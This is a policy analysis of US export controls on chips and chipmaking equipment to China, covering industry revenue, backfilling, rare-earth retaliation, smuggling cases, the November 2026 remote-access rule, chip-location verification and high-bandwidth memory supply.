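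The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, would keep some controls. In spring 2025, its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* described cutting US companies off from the entire Chinese market as "a cure worse than the disease". But it praised the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced chipmaking equipment, especially EUV machines, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Just Security borrowed that line to argue for controlling tools instead of chips, but it overstated the case by calling the machines impossible to smuggle, since SMIC and Huawei have reportedly obtained US equipment through shell companies.

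A later proposal, ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, would replace the present chip rules. The US government would ban all chip sales to listed organisations that threaten national security, such as suppliers of the Chinese military. Other Chinese companies could order any new American chip after a fixed wait, such as 6 or 12 months. The government would take no share of the revenue and would not require chipmakers to build location tracking into their products.

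ITIF's plan would withhold very little compute. At the rate Nvidia's best chips have been improving, the newest chip is about 1.6 times as fast as a year-old one, whereas the gap under the January 2026 licensing rule is about 3.5 times. Under ITIF's plan, Chinese companies without military ties could already buy as many Blackwell chips as they could afford.

ITIF and McGuire therefore both rank equipment controls above chip controls, but McGuire uses the ranking to argue for more equipment controls, while ITIF uses it to argue for fewer chip controls. ITIF's position has the same weakness as Thompson's, because a ban on machines should also drive China to make its own. ITIF admits that China may eventually get around some of the equipment barriers, but its argument relies on machines being harder to copy than chips.

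### Revenue and research

Toolmakers' sales to China rose in the first years of the broad controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five largest toolmakers took in $38 billion there in their 2024 fiscal years, 66 percent more than in 2022. China provided 39 percent of their revenue, and as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's, according to Caixin Global (2025).

Lam Research's revenue in China did fall after the October 2022 rules, from $1.53 billion in the quarter before them to $0.83 billion in the quarter to June 2023, according to OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*. That was also a bad year for memory makers, which are among Lam's main customers. Lam's Chinese revenue doubled in the following quarter and reached $2 billion in the quarter to March 2026.

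Stockpiling is the most likely reason for the growth, according to Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Chinese fabs expected more controls and bought early. In July 2024, ASML's chief executive told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment they already had. Some of the toolmakers' record sales therefore came at the expense of later years, so sales up to 2024 understate what the controls will eventually cost.

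Applied Materials' results give a better idea of that cost. Its revenue from China was $2.51 billion in the quarter to July 2026, slightly less than a year earlier, while its revenue from everywhere else rose by 39 percent (Applied Materials 2026). China's share of the total fell from 35 to 28 percent. Asianet Newsable reported that the share had peaked at 45 percent in early fiscal 2024. According to TrendForce, Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said in late 2025 that changes to trade rules had shrunk the Chinese market the company could serve.

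But Applied's research has not shrunk. It spent $1.1 billion on research, development and engineering in the July quarter, 22 percent more than a year before. If its Chinese sales had grown as fast as its other sales, its revenue would have been about $1 billion higher. Applied spends about 12 percent of its revenue on research, so it might have spent another $125 million, or 11 percent more than it did. That is a substantial loss, but the estimate assumes that the controls caused the whole shortfall and stockpiling caused none of it. The company is also not short of money, since its revenue in the next quarter rose 53 percent on the year to $10.41 billion, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

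Khan predicted in 2021 that toolmakers would recover lost Chinese sales as other countries built the fabs instead, and toolmakers have said much the same. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from global demand for wafers and does not model China separately. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said that customers who chose not to invest in China would invest elsewhere. Both men had reason to reassure investors, but Applied's 2026 results are consistent with what they said. Khan's prediction would face a harder test if spending on AI fell and fabs outside China stopped expanding.

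The cost to chip designers of losing sales to China depends on whether other customers would buy the chips. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports analysts' concern that making H200s for China would divert Nvidia's production capacity from American customers. If they are right, a ban costs Nvidia little for now, because it can use the same capacity to supply buyers at home. ITIF's argument about research budgets would become much stronger once supply caught up with demand.

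Sudden changes in the rules can be expensive even during a shortage. ITIF cited a $5.5 billion loss to Nvidia from the April 2025 restriction on the H20, about $1 billion more than the charge Nvidia eventually recorded. Nvidia had built those chips for a single market under the earlier rules, so it could not easily sell them elsewhere. A stable rule with the same limits would have cost Nvidia much less.

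### Sales that went to foreign rivals

When controls bind only American firms, foreign competitors can take over their sales, which the industry calls backfilling. The House Select Committee on the CCP measured this through equipment sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list at the time. In 2024, the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together sold these companies $786 million of equipment, 56 percent less than in 2022. Japan's Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, and the Dutch firm ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

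These figures support the critics, but the sums at stake for American firms are modest. ASML mostly did not take its sales from American firms, because none of them makes lithography machines. Tokyo Electron does compete with them directly, but even if it took its entire $1.23 billion from American rivals, that would be only about 3 percent of what China spent with the five toolmakers that year. Some of the increase at ASML and Tokyo Electron may also come from existing customers that Washington had newly listed. For example, the United States listed the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, so only its purchases after that count as restricted sales.

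American firms also found new customers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that Lam moved sales to newer firms doing the same work, which Washington did not list until December 2024. Lam may have broken no rules. Because it made up the lost sales, the listings cost it little and did little to keep equipment out of China.

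American workers may have lost more than the companies did. CSIS compared the three American toolmakers' equipment sales to China with exports of such equipment from the United States. In 2016 the sales were 1.1 times the exports, so nearly all the machines shipped from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so about two-thirds came from elsewhere. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid the controls, which at first applied mainly to goods leaving the United States. Lam built its largest factory in Malaysia, while KLA and Applied expanded in Singapore. Applied opened another campus there in 2026, at a cost of $500 million, although it attributes the expansion to worldwide demand for AI.

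More recently, Chinese customers have been asking toolmakers to remove US citizens from the supply chain. Unlike the critics, CSIS argues that the United States should tighten the controls and extend them to production abroad, because half measures bring nearly all the costs of strict controls and few of the benefits. ITIF also wants allies to share the limits on advanced tools. Backfilling is therefore an objection more to acting alone than to equipment controls in general, though the Dutch and Japanese governments have their own reasons for not going further.

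### Whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking

Critics' most serious charge is that the controls are strengthening the industry they were meant to hold back. ITIF claims that the United States is speeding up China's rise, and the Asia Society found that restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds.

CSIS replies that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. A 2006 government plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. The 2015 roadmap, which set the 2025 target for a Chinese immersion DUV machine, also set a goal for Chinese companies to supply half the equipment for 90 to 32 nm production before 2020. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad American rules. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells, and of the machines that make them, without any US export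 controls.

CSIS therefore doubts that selling more would reduce China's commitment. It argues that if the United States sold China nuclear submarines, China would buy and copy them while still funding its own shipyards. The comparison is imperfect because a navy eventually has to build its own submarines, whatever they cost, while the manager of a commercial fab would usually prefer a reliable Applied machine to a Chinese one that might ruin wafers.

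The history shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, but they may have made it easier to achieve by giving fabs a reason to accept worse tools. One of CSIS's own examples suggests they did. In 2019, a year after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE, YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to replace American products. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared future ones.

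CSIS concedes that the controls increased the desire for Chinese tools, but argues that desire is not enough to replace foreign ones. The 2022 and 2023 rules also deprived Chinese toolmakers of American parts and expertise, and the toolmakers' research spending grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. But the paper's data stop in 2024, and later figures support the critics more. CSIS estimated that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, and cited an outside estimate of 15 percent. By 2025 the Chinese industry association put their share at 35 percent. The sources may measure share differently, and the Chinese share of a fab's purchases rises when it finishes stockpiling foreign machines, even if it buys no more Chinese ones. Still, such a large rise makes it likely that the controls sped up the switch to Chinese tools.

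The differences between types of tool suggest that controls were not the main cause of Chinese toolmakers' progress. If they were, Chinese toolmakers should have advanced fastest where the controls were strictest. Instead, their share in lithography, which faces the strictest controls, was less than half their share in etching and deposition. CSIS cites a Bernstein Research analysis that found the same pattern across the chip industry, with progress depending mostly on how complex the product and its market were. Withholding a machine that China could soon copy may therefore give away a market in return for a short delay, but this risk is much lower for EUV machines. This favours ITIF's narrow list over a ban on every tool for 300 mm wafers.

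Even when China succeeds in replacing imports, the domestic product can be worse than what it could have bought abroad. Another Asia Society analysis cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips. The critics still need to show that the gains to Chinese suppliers outweigh such losses to Chinese customers.

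### Which American companies gain

Adding up the losses at Nvidia and the toolmakers overstates the cost to the United States, because other American companies benefit from the controls. Chris Miller (2025), who wrote *Chip War*, made this point in *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, published in The Washington Post two days after President Trump approved the H200 sales. He explained that limits on chipmaking equipment hurt toolmakers but help chip producers by holding back their Chinese competitors. Limits on chips hurt designers such as Nvidia but help American cloud companies, whose Chinese rivals then have less computing power to rent out.

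The same reasoning extends to the other layers:

| Control | Who loses sales | Who may benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Applied, Lam and KLA; ASML and Tokyo Electron if allies join | Chipmakers outside China; Chinese toolmakers |
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD and their suppliers | US cloud companies and AI developers; Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nvidia and AMD, if Huawei can make fewer chips; in time, CXMT |
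| Design software | US software firms | Their Chinese competitors |
| Remote access | Data centres that rent to Chinese companies | US AI developers |

Memory makers lose Chinese customers for HBM, but they benefit from equipment controls that slow the growth of CXMT and YMTC, which compete with them in ordinary memory. Cloud companies can also lose Chinese tenants under one rule and benefit from another that removes Chinese competitors.

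Their lobbying has followed these interests fairly closely. Microsoft opposed the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on chip exports. In 2025 Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made it harder to sell advanced chips to China. Miller attributes the change to chip shortages and to the prospect of Chinese cloud companies using American hardware to compete abroad. He also argues that the government's 25 percent fee on chip sales may be a poor bargain for the country, because American companies often earn higher margins selling AI services that run on the chips.

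A company's interest helps predict which control it will favour, but it does not show that its argument is wrong. American toolmakers have an obvious reason to complain that Tokyo Electron can sell where they cannot, but the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants to restrict their sales further, found from the companies' own sales data that they were right. Interest is a stronger reason to doubt a claim that only the company can check. For example, nobody outside Nvidia or Applied Materials can say with confidence which research projects those companies would cancel if they lost the Chinese market.

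### Rare earths and the cost of new controls

Chinese retaliation may hurt companies that have no stake in chips. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced controls on five more, and on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States controls foreign chips made with American tools.

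After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported on 9 November that Beijing had extended the suspension by only two months. The April licensing has continued throughout, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also granted a similar short extension to its suspension of the December 2024 gallium and germanium ban, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

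| Chinese measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US (December 2024) | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

Chip controls are only partly to blame for this. The April licensing came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and was mainly a response to them. The October measures fit the critics' account better. They followed soon after BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, a change that affected far more Chinese firms than a typical listing.

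The threat has already changed American policy. In 2025 it led Washington to lift restrictions on chip design software, which China could not easily have replaced. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption also led to the decision to allow H200 sales. If so, Washington made a concession that China did not much want, since Beijing later restricted H200 imports itself.

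The risk of retaliation matters more for ranking new controls than existing ones. The United States can keep denying China EUV machines without giving Beijing a new grievance. A countrywide ban on older DUV machines or on all tools for 300 mm wafers would threaten much of a trade worth $38 billion in 2024, and China would have strong reasons to respond. The controls that would hurt Chinese chipmakers most are probably the most likely to provoke retaliation, so the critics' objection is strongest against the measures equipment hawks most want to add.

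If the United States and its allies found other sources of magnets, new equipment controls would carry less risk and should rank higher. Until then, the benefits of a ban on DUV machines have to outweigh the risk of magnet shortages at American carmakers and missile factories, and none of the estimates of withheld compute include that risk.

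## The case for enforcement before new restrictions

A new ban on chipmaking equipment might lead Beijing to cut off magnet exports again. Enforcing the existing rules looks less risky. Some people would put enforcement first for the more basic reason that a control withholds little compute if companies can easily get around it, however well Washington chose the item. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to address smuggling, remote access and the US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

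*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains the problem from an engineer's point of view. The chip controls rely on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent compute, but they provide no way to do any of this.

The senators' list includes gaps in both enforcement and the rules themselves. Smuggling is already illegal, so stopping it takes inspectors, investigators and better tracking. Renting chips abroad was mostly legal until November 2026, so Washington had to write a new rule to stop it.

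### Chips, machines and rented compute

Chips are the hardest hardware to track. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and others through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. But they are not allowed to avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if a deal looks suspicious. Foreign resellers are liable too, but the Justice Department has to extradite them before it can put them on trial. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking every chip through this network is not feasible.

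Lithography machines are much easier to locate, because there are few of them and they need regular servicing by their maker's engineers. But a machine's location does not show which chips it is making, and the existing rules often depend on that. Other chipmaking tools are easier to divert than lithography machines, as the reported purchases through shell companies suggest.

Customs cannot inspect rented compute because nothing crosses a border. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But rented compute may be easier to control than smuggled chips once a rule covers it. The data centre's operator has billing records and can cut off a customer immediately, whereas a chip that has reached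 China keeps working. Ansari thinks monitoring through these records is possible today, although each provider can see only its own customers.

### How much compute smugglers have moved

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. That is a quarter to a third of China's total compute. It is also slightly more than the computing power Huawei produced in 2025, even if Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, all of them 910Cs.

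Nanos and colleagues' estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips seems higher. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could power about a million of them. If many of the chips were newer Blackwells, which do more work per watt, the total computing power would be higher still. Chips that arrived in 2026 may explain part of the difference.

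By Epoch AI's figure, stopping half the smuggling would have left China with about an eighth to a sixth less compute. Few of the new restrictions under discussion could have kept that much compute from China over the same period. But better enforcement now would affect only future shipments. Smugglers also already seem unable to meet demand, since the price of H200 servers in mainland China has tripled.

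### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment also accuses them of staging an inspection to hide that the equipment had already left, according to Avellar and Grunewald. If the accusations are true, even an in-person inspection can fail when the inspectors don't test what they are shown.

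The Megaspeed case has attracted far more attention, and its central allegation remains unproved. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that provides compute to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Diverting the chips would have been illegal, whereas renting compute to Chinese customers generally was not.

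The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents made checks in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). By then Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

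Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. It stands by a December 2025 statement that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence" of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia also says investigators debunked the claims in 2025. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

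Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), police had found no offence by mid-November. But the prime minister said a week later that the investigation would continue.

The case moved slowly. Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the blacklisting. The company could have used that time to look for other suppliers if it was diverting chips, and if it was not, it spent about two years under suspicion without a clear answer.

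More staff might not have made the government act sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. House Democrats have asked Lutnick for records on whether anyone halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

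### What the November 2026 rule requires

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is in another country. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, after its retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to the same Chinese company.

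The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers such arrangements. The bureau released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give restricted companies significant compute. It does not ban renting. The licence requirement also covers indirect access, as well as re-exports and transfers of chips already abroad. The restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba.

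The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s, in one data centre or several that work as one. That is less than 1 percent of a cluster of 100,000 chips. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for experiments or a small service, but far fewer than the largest training runs use.

The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if the data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that putting the chips inside a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. Data centres that already supply such customers and miss the February 2027 deadline for a licence will "face future export restrictions".

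BIS will decide applications case by case, so how much compute the rule withholds will depend partly on those decisions. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees. This could be a large exemption, since some of the Chinese companies that want the most compute for AI models, including ByteDance and Alibaba, also run shopping or social media platforms. Officials will need to know what the rented chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

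A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Department chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and it can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

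Some public descriptions of the rule are wrong. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) places the affected data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but the rule applies when the customers are headquartered there. On 20 November President Trump said, "We’re not allowing data centers to go into other countries", but the rule contains no such ban. According to EconoTimes, he offered no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

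### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Avellar and Grunewald give their own ratings of ten ways to verify that buyers are complying with chip controls. They think all ten could be in place within about a year.

| Method | What it can establish | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Whether the paperwork for a sample of chips matches the licence | Low | Low |
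| On-site inspections | Which chips are in a building that day | High | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Which chips are in a building, without a visit | Medium | Medium, during set-up |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | The same, where fixed cameras are impractical | Medium | Medium |
| Random requests to return chips | Whether particular chips are still in the country | High | Medium |
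| Timing of a chip's replies | Whether a running chip is near a known server | High | Low |
| Stricter customer checks | Who really owns a buyer | Medium | Low |
| Audits of those checks | Whether exporters did them properly | Medium | Low |
| Comparison of declared use with the buyer's business | Whether the declared use is plausible | Low | Low |
| Audits of compute supplied by cloud companies | How much each customer receives | Medium | Medium |

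The timing method relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres. The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of the server and can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can slow a reply from a nearby building.

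Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper annual figure is about the price of 400 H200s at $30,000 each. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it cannot find one stored in a warehouse. A skilled adversary could also interfere with the measurements.

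BIS could detect chips that disappear before installation by asking owners to return a random sample. It would first have to create a central register of serial numbers. It would then pick numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, a request for 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, BIS would need to request about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

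Returns are more of a burden than Avellar and Grunewald suggest. They argue that data centres swap out faulty chips anyway, citing a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips replaces nine a year, so a single request for 20 would more than double the number it removes that year. Returns are better suited to checking suspicious buyers or very large data centres than to checking everyone routinely.

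On-site inspections are similarly limited because they take so much labour. Avellar and Grunewald would save them for risky exports and cases where a cheaper method reveals something odd. After the alleged Super Micro deception, they also want inspectors to verify the identity of the staff they meet and test that the equipment works.

Under stricter customer checks, exporters could compare corporate filings and other public records to find a restricted company behind an unfamiliar buyer. Checking before a sale could prevent it, but would not show what happens to the chips afterwards.

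Locating chips does not help much with the November rule, because a chip rented to a Chinese company may be exactly where its licence says it should be. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, would therefore do little about renting. The most relevant checks are on who owns a customer and how much compute it receives. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both as only medium, and auditors do not yet check the amount of compute for export-control purposes.

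It would be even harder to establish what a customer is doing with the chips, which matters for the recommender exemption. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Detecting training would also not be enough, because companies train recommender systems too. Chips that measure their own use would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread, so they could not help much before 2032.

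### What BIS can afford

The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, about the price of 15,000 H200 chips. This has to cover all of BIS's work, including licensing and enforcement for many products besides chips. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS uses outdated technology and that even the full amount would not close its resource gap.

The proposal would therefore leave much of the checking to exporters and independent auditors. BIS would approve the auditors, follow up on suspicious findings and punish violations. No system for approving auditors exists yet, and one would need to guard against conflicts of interest, because exporters who choose and pay their own auditors may prefer lenient ones.

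The November rule adds to BIS's work. The agency now has to consider licences for chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, which have large data-centre industries, and judge how much compute is reaching Chinese customers elsewhere. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. If licence applications pile up, the delays will also affect buyers with no connection to China.

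### The burden on lawful buyers

Data centres now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and operators with several sites may need to separate Chinese customers' compute from everyone else's. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how linked sites are added up to be major issues in the public comments, due by 19 January 2027. It also considers some of the rule's statements about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal open to challenge. Companies that relied on BIS's advice that cloud computing fell outside its rules have good reason to object if the government now treats their old contracts as violations.

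A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor, because of the exemption for American companies, can install in Malaysia after filing reports. The United States may reasonably trust its own companies more, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage, and foreign governments may suspect this was partly intended. Beijing has called the controls "economic coercion", so closing a gap in an old rule can cause almost as much friction as adding a new one.

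How much privacy is lost depends on the method. A timing check sends the chip an empty message and does not need to read anyone's data. Cameras and inspections expose the inside of a data centre, and audits of compute could reveal how quickly a company is expanding its AI work. Ansari describes a less intrusive proposal, in which cloud companies count the chip-hours each customer uses without looking at its code or data. Those counts would be enough to apply a threshold, but not to show whether a customer was running a recommender system or a chatbot.

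Verification can also create security risks. Hackers who broke into a central register would learn where the world's most valuable AI chips were, and if they took over the timing servers, they could falsify the results. Foreign buyers may worry about even a limited American check on hardware they own. Some might buy from Huawei instead if it could offer them enough chips, but for now it can barely supply China.

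### Where enforcement should come first

The case for putting enforcement first is strongest for AI chips. US license applications to sell Nvidia's best chips to China already face a presumption of denial, so lowering the performance limits further would not stop those chips from being smuggled in. Checking a chip's location by timing its signals costs little, and even an imperfect system would make smuggling riskier and more expensive.

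The November rule is harder to classify. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes." But it did so by restricting something that had been legal. People who want enforcement before new restrictions can support the rule only if they count closing a gap in the law as enforcement. By that definition, many of the equipment controls McGuire wants would also count as enforcement.

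Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would achieve less for chipmaking machines than it would for chips. China bought most of its immersion DUV machines legally, so even perfect enforcement would not have stopped those sales. A new countrywide ban could be easier to enforce than the present rules, because officials would no longer have to work out which Chinese fab was using a machine or what it was making. They would also have to track only dozens of machines a year, compared with hundreds of thousands of chips.

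## Which input limits China's own AI chip production

A wider ban on chipmaking machines would reduce China's output of AI chips only if its chipmakers are short of what those machines produce. Each of Huawei's Ascend chips needs processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and most also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei also needs software to design the chips. If one of these inputs is much scarcer than the others, tighter limits on the rest will have little or no effect on output.

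### From memory die to finished chip

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches deep holes through the silicon, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It stacks the dies on a base die that exchanges data with the processor. The copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), connect the layers.

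A packaging company places the finished memory stacks beside the processor dies on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary memory sits further away on the circuit board and has far fewer connections to the processor. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two processor dies with eight memory stacks.

Stacking is difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a hypothetical 97 percent chance of being good, 78 percent of eight-layer stacks and 69 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

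Memory makers can sell HBM separately from processors, and this makes a control on it possible.

### Why AI chips need the bandwidth

Processor speed has grown much faster than memory speed, so an AI chip can spend much of its time waiting for data. The wait is longest when a model is writing an answer. It is shorter when the model is reading the user's prompt, because the chip can process many tokens at once and does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches.

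Huawei has designed its newest chips around this difference. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same processor dies, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR is meant for reading prompts, and would be only about 40 percent as fast as the 950DT at writing an answer for a single user.

Huawei says both chips use its own HBM, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. It has not disclosed where or how the memory is made, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM, and its low bandwidth suggests something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory that the Chinese company CXMT already makes in volume. If so, Huawei can sell the 950PR without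 using any of its scarce HBM.

### What the December 2024 controls cover

The US limit on HBM's bandwidth per square millimetre bans HBM2E and every later generation. No Chinese company could make HBM2E when BIS announced the rule, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, and Huawei was using Samsung's version in its Ascend 910B. The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix because both make their memory with American equipment. According to CSIS, suppliers can still sell China the older HBM2, but only directly to the final user, who may not put it in AI chips.

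BIS announced the HBM ban on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in between. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, that was enough for 700,000 working chips, more than the 653,000 SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make in all of 2025.

The rule also treats HBM differently once it is attached to a processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes how smugglers reportedly exploit this. A chip design firm orders processors too weak for data centre use, and packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Export rules classify the package by its processor, so it can go to Hong Kong. Couriers then carry the packages into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and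 throw away the processors, though many of the memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

This account comes from The Information, which relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes. But SemiAnalysis had described a similar scheme in early 2025 and believed that exposure had stopped it.

China can also buy much of the equipment it needs to make HBM. BIS put one Chinese memory maker, XMC, under some of its strictest rules but left CXMT, the leading one, off the Entity List. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which sells CXMT equipment. Coverage of the tools themselves is uneven, as Epoch AI found when it examined the steps in stacking chips:

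| Step | Main toolmakers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling them with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Barely |
| Cutting out the dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Bonding dies directly, copper to copper | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
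| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Today's HBM mostly uses tiny solder bumps, so the gap in copper bonding matters more for later generations.

### The bottleneck formula

A chip needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one sets the number Huawei can finish:

finished chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

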